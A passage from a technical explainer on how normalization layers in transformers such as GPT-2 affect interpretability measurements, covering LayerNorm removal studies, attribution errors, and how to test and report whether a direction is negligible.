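Frozen-scale attribution is exact in models without LayerNorm. For the attention heads of GPT-2 Small, its average error was 49% in the original model, 58% in the control, and zero in the model without LayerNorm. The error is zero there because the denominator is already fixed, so freezing it changes nothing.

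Baroni and colleagues expected attribution patching to improve as well. This method estimates the effect of replacing an activation with the corresponding one from another prompt. It does so by multiplying the difference between the two activations by a gradient. They tested it on 480 prompts in which the model must complete a sentence with the right name, patching the residual stream before each block. The error did not fall; the average improvement across layers was −0.026, with a standard deviation of 0.082. The main source of error must therefore lie elsewhere, probably in the attention softmax and the MLPs. For an analyst testing an unread direction, removing the denominators does not make gradients reliable for large changes.

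The results for entropy neurons show that a neuron's weights are a poor guide to its effect. In the original GPT-2 Medium, replacing the activations of the top three entropy neurons with their averages lowered the entropy by over 3% and changed the loss by 0.1%. In the version without LayerNorm, the same replacement changes neither, even though these neurons still have long output vectors that point mostly into the unembedding's near-kernel.

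The models without LayerNorm are also overconfident. In GPT-2 Medium, average prediction entropy fell from 2.86 to 2.53. Losing the entropy neurons explains only part of this. When Baroni and colleagues disabled the top three neurons in the GPT-2 Small control, its entropy matched that of the model without LayerNorm, but the two models' losses still differed by about 0.06 nats.

### What the original model still uses

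The 2025 paper concluded that LayerNorm "cannot play a substantial role in language modeling". Baroni, Khara and colleagues presented the work at ICLR 2026 under a narrower title, *Small Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, and their abstract now describes LayerNorm as "not essential at inference to maintain comparable performance in these models".

A GPT-2 model can learn to do almost as well with fixed scales, but that does not mean the original model can do without its varying ones. Replacing all of them at once broke the model, and removing even one typically made the loss spike until further training brought it down.

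Fine-tuning also changed how the model works. In the original GPT-2 Medium, the norm of the first token's residual stream jumps from about 500 to 3,600 in one early layer. In the model without LayerNorm, it stays between about 300 and 500 throughout. The share of heads that strongly attend to the first token fell from 55% to 45%. An analyst therefore can't cite these models as evidence that an unread direction is harmless in the original GPT-2, where the direction still has to pass the tolerance test.

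### Removal in other models

*You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning* (Heimersheim, 2024) introduced the method, using 500 million tokens to remove LayerNorm from GPT-2 Small. The later version needed less than a third as many. The same group started on Pythia models but ran out of time, and the ICLR slides by Baroni and colleagues still list generalization beyond GPT-2 XL as an open question.

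Kanavalau and colleagues provide independent evidence. They removed normalization gradually from all chosen layers at once. Each layer's output is a weighted mix of ordinary normalization and a fixed linear map, and the weight on normalization falls smoothly from 1 to 0 during training. They trained RMSNorm models with 1 to 30 million parameters on simple stories, with six random seeds per configuration. Removing every normalization except the final one raised the loss by 0.7 to 1.5%. Removing the final one too raised it by 0.8 to 1.8%, excluding one run with an unusually high loss.

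They also fine-tuned the four GPT-2 models. Their GPT-2 XL with no normalization had an average loss of 2.65 on the unfiltered Pile, compared with 2.47 for the control and 130 for Baroni and colleagues' version. Removing LayerNorm therefore doesn't have to cause such a large failure, though the gap between their model and the control is still larger than on ordinary web text.

The final normalization was the hardest to remove. While it is in place, lengthening the last hidden state has no effect on the loss. Without it, training can lower the loss by making the logits larger wherever the correct token already leads, so the logits keep growing. Kanavalau and colleagues stopped this growth by penalizing the last hidden state when its length departed from a fixed value.

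*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) removed all 25 normalization layers from a model about the size of GPT-2 but with a different attention function, sparsemax, which can give tokens a weight of exactly zero. The loss rose by only 0.0087 nats, to 3.206. This was a single run, and the baseline was the model before 5,000 further training steps, so the extra training may hide some of the increase in loss caused by removing normalization.

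None of these tests covers a large RMSNorm model such as Llama or Qwen, where a few coordinates can dominate the denominator. Kanavalau and colleagues say they did not test models with such outliers. A constant scale is likely to fit these models worst, because their denominators at the first token and at ordinary tokens can differ by a factor of ten or more.

### Common errors and their signs

**Averaging away the first token.** In a text of 1,000 tokens, suppose a direction holds 99% of the first token's squared length and 0.1% of every other token's. Its average share is only 0.2%, but removing it multiplies the first token's readouts by ten, and many later tokens attend to the first. Two signs of this error are a maximum share far above the median and a loss that rises at tokens whose own scale ratio is close to 1. A model can be sensitive to changes at the first token. *Transformers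 Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* handled the first position separately while fine-tuning GPT-2, and ending this special treatment afterwards almost always caused a loss spike from which the model did not recover.

A gradient misses the scale effect of a perpendicular unread vector, so an analyst should test the vector at several lengths. Doubling a short perpendicular vector roughly quadruples $1-c$, whereas a first-order effect would only double. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) treats the normalization denominator as a constant when computing gradients, because normalization boosts the remaining components after an ablation and makes the removed one look less important. This is reasonable for estimating direct contributions, but an attribution that freezes the scale can't test the scale effect.

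Testing only the final normalization can miss a direction's effect on earlier layers, because the direction's share may be small by the end of the network even though those layers responded to it. To check for this, an analyst can multiply the original logits by the final scale ratio and compute the divergence this alone would cause. If the measured divergence is clearly larger, earlier layers contributed. In models without biases, a change in token order also suggests that they did.

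**Deleting a component whose average matters.** The usual sign, familiar from massive activations, is that deleting the component has a large effect but replacing it with its average has a small one. This comparison can mislead when the component's sign varies. If the component along $k$ is +10 at half of the tokens and −10 at the others, its average is zero, so replacing it with its average is the same as deleting it. Yet its squared length is always 100, so a fixed change to the gain might correct the damage.

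**The denominator does not always add to the damage.** *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) studied two models that combine full-attention layers with a form of attention that needs less compute. It deleted the four largest coordinates from the inputs to the full-attention layers, then repeated the deletion while keeping the original normalization denominators at those inputs. The scores below are averages over four tasks that require the model to find or recall information.

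| Model | Intact | Deleted, scale recomputed | Deleted, scale frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 340 million parameters | 28.9% | 4.5% | 15.2% |
| 1.3 billion parameters | 47.1% | 28.9% | 22.3% |

The new denominators worsened the damage in the smaller model but partly compensated for it in the larger one, so even the direction of the scale's effect can't be predicted from a result in another model. The intact models outperformed both versions with the coordinates deleted on average, so losing the coordinates themselves also did harm.

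Models such as OLMo 2 and 3 normalize each sublayer's output before adding it to the residual stream, so summing the raw outputs gives the wrong stream. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (2026) made this mistake for a direction associated with refusals in OLMo-3-7B-Instruct and obtained 3.05 times the true total. The original check missed the error because it only required the sum to be at least 90% of the true value. The corrected procedure multiplies each contribution by the output normalization's gain and divides it by the normalization's denominator, then requires the sum to be between 90% and 110% of the true value. Skipping the normalization would also lead an analyst to overestimate how much a sublayer writes into the kernel.

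### What to do when a direction fails

If the scale change is nearly constant, the easiest remedy is to correct the gains. Estimating the correction factors requires a sample of text, and applying them changes the model's weights slightly. The factors may fit badly on text unlike the sample, so the corrected model needs to be tested on other data.

If the component's length varies, an analyst can replace the component with another vector from the common kernel that has the same length at each token (after centring, for LayerNorm). At the final normalization, this preserves the output exactly, so an analyst compressing the model can reduce a 12-dimensional kernel component to a single number, its length, rather than discarding it. In earlier layers, the analyst still has to run the model, since later sublayers may write into the kernel. The replacement shows only that the component's direction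 within the kernel doesn't matter, and its length may still matter.

A third option is to claim irrelevance only at fixed scale. This requires no further computation and is enough for dividing a logit among components, but the claim no longer covers deletion. It would justify saying that a neuron makes no direct contribution to the logits at fixed scale, but not that the neuron has no effect.

The last option is to study a model without LayerNorm, where the kernel argument is valid. The GPT-2 versions are free to download. Producing them took Baroni and colleagues 1.5 GPU hours for GPT-2 Small and 26 for GPT-2 XL, not counting failed runs and the search for workable settings. Because fine-tuning changes the weights, the analyst has to recompute the common kernel. Conclusions apply only to the new model, which has higher loss, is overconfident and carries a risk of rare extreme failures.

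Keeping only the final normalization is a useful compromise. In the versions by Kanavalau and colleagues that keep it, as in Olmo 3, an exactly unread direction can act only through the final denominator. The limits on the kernel share therefore apply even to a direction added in the first layer. Removing the internal normalization layers also made text generation up to 1.18 times as fast in their test of a 30-million-parameter model.

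### What to report

Readers can check a claim that a direction is negligible only if they know what the analyst changed and where. The analyst should report the point in the network, the type of normalization, the read-in matrices covered and the largest relative response among those matrices. The analyst should also state what replaced the component along the direction, and whether they adjusted any gains or froze any denominators.

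The results should include the median, 99.9th percentile and maximum divergence as well as the average, to show how uneven the effect is. They should also include the kernel share and scale ratio at each normalization layer, to show where the effect arises. Figures for the first token should be reported separately, and the effects at frozen and recomputed scale should both be given in nats. The report should also state the number and type of texts used, because a direction whose effect is small enough to ignore on web pages may matter on code.

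A claim with this information might read: "We removed $k$ after block 20 at every token and recomputed all later denominators. On 50,000 tokens from 2,000 web pages and code files, the average divergence was 0.0004 nats, and the divergence was below 0.01 nats at 99.9% of tokens. The largest divergence was 0.03 nats, at the first token of a sequence." Someone with a stricter tolerance could reject the conclusion without repeating the experiment.
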